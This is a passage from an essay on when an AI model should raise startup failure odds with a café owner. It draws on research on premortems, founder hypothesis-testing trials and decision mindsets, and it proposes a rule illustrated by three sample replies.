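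It also suggests a more useful approach, in which an assistant privately forecasts the café's first year several times and checks where the forecasts differ. For the basketball games, Reber and colleagues found that five forecasts produced 61% of the distinct questions that nine produced. If three forecasts for the café assume that staff at the nearby hospital can go out for lunch and two assume they can't, the assistant has found a question the owner can answer with a phone call.

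Telling a model to run a premortem doesn't reliably improve its probabilities. Schoenegger and colleagues tested this instruction, among other prompts, on 2024 models. It improved the average Brier score by 0.008, slightly less than the base-rate instruction did. After they corrected for the number of prompts, the gain wasn't distinguishable from chance even in their simpler analysis.

### Causes and probabilities

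That is roughly what one would expect, because a list of causes doesn't include probabilities. If an owner has dealt with every cause in the table except the half-empty offices, the café may be almost as likely to fail as before, even though the owner may feel three quarters safer.

A base rate has the opposite weakness, because an owner who knows that 30 of 100 similar cafés broke even within six months still doesn't know what to do next.

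The two become more useful together if the record also shows why cafés missed the target. Suppose building work ran late at 20 of the other 70 cafés. If the delay was the only reason those 20 missed the target, ruling out late building work would raise an owner's chance from 30% to 50%. If half of the 20 would have missed it anyway, the chance would rise only to 40%. (These figures are invented, and few owners will find a record this detailed.) The calculation also gives an upper limit on how much confidence an owner should recover after fixing one problem.

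An assistant can also build the base rate into the premortem by asking the owner to imagine an ordinary result instead of a spectacular failure: "It's month 18 and you've only just broken even. What took so long, and what did you live on?" This resembles the instruction that removed the optimistic bias in Buehler and colleagues' computer exercise, where students described how they might plausibly finish at their usual time. This version may suit the café better than Klein's because a slow start is more likely than a disaster and harder to plan for than it sounds.

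### Founders who test their plans

Some causes on a premortem list are guesses that an owner can check before opening. Researchers have tested whether teaching founders to check such guesses changes their decisions, beginning with *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo et al., 2020). The trial followed 116 Italian startups for about a year, and every founder received ten training sessions.

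*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined that trial with three newer ones in Milan, Turin and London, covering 759 firms in total. About 18% of the firms were in food services, so this evidence is more relevant to a café than most research on startups.

In each trial, the researchers randomly assigned firms to two versions of the same course. Both groups learned to map out a business on one page, interview customers and run surveys. One group could use these tools as they liked. The other also learned to explain why the business should work, turn that explanation into claims that could prove false, test them and revise their beliefs. One British founder who sold electronics believed customers wanted solutions and didn't care about technical details. He advertised some memory cards as the solution for a particular device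 and others simply as memory cards, and the first kind sold much better.

A café owner might reason that hospital staff will walk two minutes for better coffee than the canteen's. If so, at least 40 of them should buy a cup each morning from a borrowed cart. Before the first morning, the owner writes down that they won't sign the lease if the average over two weeks is below 20. Without a limit set in advance, a hopeful owner can explain away almost any result.

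The training changed three things:

- **Stopping.** Founders who learned to test their ideas were 9.8 percentage points more likely to abandon them. Since 34% of all the firms stopped, this is roughly 39% against 29%. On average, they also stopped 2.7 weeks sooner.
- **Changing course.** The 2020 trial had found that trained founders made more major changes to their product or customers. The larger sample showed no clear effect on the total number of changes. Trained founders were 8.3 points more likely to make exactly one, and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two.
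- **Revenue.** Trained firms took in about €7,000 more on average, over periods of up to 16 months.

The revenue figure is the least certain. Many firms earned nothing, and the most successful earned about €1.49 million. That one firm would add about €3,900 to the average of a group of 380, more than half of the reported gap. The effect was positive in all four trials but clearly distinguishable from chance in only one. Still, the averages include the firms that stopped, so the extra stopping evidently didn't reduce the trained group's overall revenue.

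It is harder to tell whether the right founders stopped. Camuffo and colleagues treat stopping as a benefit because it saves people from spending years on a poor idea, but we can't know how an abandoned café would have done. They suggest that the training made founders demand stronger evidence before believing in an idea. Morton and Paul, by contrast, allow someone committed to a goal to demand stronger evidence before concluding that they will fail. Both could be right if founders question an idea before they commit to it.

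Nobody in these trials told founders the odds. The founders who stopped did so after examining their own ideas, so critics of base rates can fairly cite the trials as support. But the training took weeks of classes and personal feedback, and it raised founders' use of the method by only about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. We should expect a smaller effect from an assistant that mentions hypotheses in one paragraph.

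### Before the lease and after it

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes a deliberative mindset, in which a person weighs whether to pursue a goal, from an implemental mindset, in which the person has committed to the goal and plans how to reach it. He and Heinz Heckhausen compared the decision to Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon, after which there was no point in debating whether to cross.

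In a 1989 experiment, Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney put people into one mindset or the other, then asked them to judge how much control they had over a light that came on whether or not they pressed a button. When it came on often, people who had been planning a project overestimated their control more than people who had been weighing an undecided question. Shelley Taylor and Gollwitzer reported in 1995 that people weighing a decision also viewed themselves less favorably and felt more vulnerable to misfortune.

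This suggests that people take in discouraging odds better while they are still deciding. A 2003 study by David Armor and Taylor offers a reason to withhold the odds once they have decided. The researchers had some participants consider whether to take part in a scavenger hunt and others plan how they would do it. The planners expected to do better and did, and their higher expectations seemed to explain at least part of the difference.

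Effort in a scavenger hunt brings results within the hour, but a café's success also depends on customers. Other experiments also found that optimism helped performance less than people expected. Armor and Taylor's result is therefore a reason not to interrupt an owner who is painting the walls to mention the failure rate, but only a weak reason to withhold that rate when the same owner is about to renew a loan.

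The research also makes it harder to identify the right moment to give the odds. An owner who asks for a business plan is already planning, even if they haven't signed anything, and working on the plan may itself make them more optimistic. The assistant should judge whether the decision has been made by what the owner has signed and paid. If it went by the owner's mood, it would conclude that the decision was over while the owner could still freely back out.

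Someone who decides to open a café commits again when they borrow money, hire staff or decide to carry on after a bad spring. They can set the date of the next decision in advance: "On 1 October we'll look at the bank balance and decide whether to continue." They can then spend the summer running the café without having to wonder every week whether it will fail.

### A proposed rule

The evidence suggests that an assistant's default should vary with the situation. The rule below is an untested proposal, and supporters of each of the four positions have grounds to object to part of it.

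| Consideration | What the assistant would do | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| What the user asked | Answer a request for a forecast. If the task includes a doubtful figure, add a note beside it. For a logo or a menu, normally leave the odds out. | Supporters of base rates, because people who ask only for logos may never hear the figure |
| Size and reversibility of the loss | If the loss would take years to earn back, raise the risk once without being asked. If it is small, at most offer a forecast. | Supporters of user choice, because the assistant decides which losses call for a warning |
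| Quality of the reference class | Give a rate only with its source and what it measures. If there is no good rate, admit it and check the plan's own numbers. | Supporters of base rates, who think a crude rate usually beats the plan's details. Supporters of the particular plan would check its numbers first in any case. |
| Stage of the decision | Raise the odds before the user signs or pays. Later, raise them only when another costly choice depends on them. | Those who see a plan as a commitment, because an owner can commit before signing anything |
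| Who else bears the risk | Let users decline forecasts about their own losses, but label targets as targets in anything a lender or partner will read. | Supporters of user choice, because almost every plan affects someone else |

These considerations can conflict. Someone who asks only for a logo might mention that they are putting their life savings into a lease next week. Here the size of the possible loss should outweigh the narrowness of the request, so the advisor should speak up, but only once and only while the user can still back out. A one-sentence offer to check the figures would be enough.

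If the owner says they know the odds and don't want to discuss them, the assistant should drop the subject, for the autonomy reasons discussed earlier. An explicit refusal should override everything except the interests of other people, so the assistant still shouldn't tell the bank that six months is typical.

The second row requires judging how much is too much to lose. "Years to earn back" is a rough threshold that depends on income, since a barista would need much longer than a surgeon to earn back $60,000. Users rarely state their income, so the assistant may have to ask, which some people will find more intrusive than hearing a statistic.

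### Three replies to the café owner

Tone matters as well as content. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had about 1,000 people rate AI replies that ranged from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence rose as the replies became more supportive, then fell when the support became excessive. The replies concerned quarrels at work and at home, and people's trust in a reply doesn't show that it was right. But the result favours a mildly warm tone over a critical or gushing one.

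Suppose first that the owner has asked for a business plan, hasn't signed the lease and hasn't mentioned the odds. The loss would be large and the owner can still avoid it, so the assistant raises the risk:

> The plan is ready, but I'd look at month six before sending it to anyone. I couldn't find good figures on how long cafés take to break even. In one American study, about half of small counter-service restaurants closed within three years. Your $20,000 reserve covers six to seven months of losses, so even a one-month delay could use it up. Since you haven't signed the lease, would you like to see how a cheaper fit-out would change those numbers?

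The reply rightly doesn't present the closure rate as a forecast of the break-even date. A supporter of the particular plan might cut the sentence about the closure rate, since the cash calculation makes the point without it, but a supporter of base rates would probably keep it because the owner's estimate of monthly losses may be as hopeful as the break-even date.

Now suppose that the owner signed last week, has already discussed the odds and wants a schedule for opening:

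> Congratulations on the lease. Everything else has to wait for the permit and the electrician, so I'd arrange both this week. I've also added a date at the end of month three to compare sales with the plan. If losses run at $3,000 a month, you'll still have about $11,000 then, which gives you time to change something.

This reply contains no odds. It sets a date in month three for the owner to decide again, and the figure for the remaining cash explains the timing. Some supporters of base rates would want a reminder that the café may well be behind schedule by then, but the owner has already heard this and can no longer use it to avoid the lease.

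Finally, suppose that the owner hasn't signed and has refused a forecast, but the plan is going to a bank and half of the $60,000 belongs to the owner's husband:

> I've finished the plan and haven't added a forecast. In the bank's copy, I've labeled month six "owner's target" because I have no evidence that it's typical. Since half of the savings are your husband's, you could ask whether he'd like a forecast before you both commit.

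The owner can turn down a forecast only on their own behalf, and the husband may not know that he could have one. That is a reason to include the last sentence, even though the owner may feel that it is none of the assistant's business.
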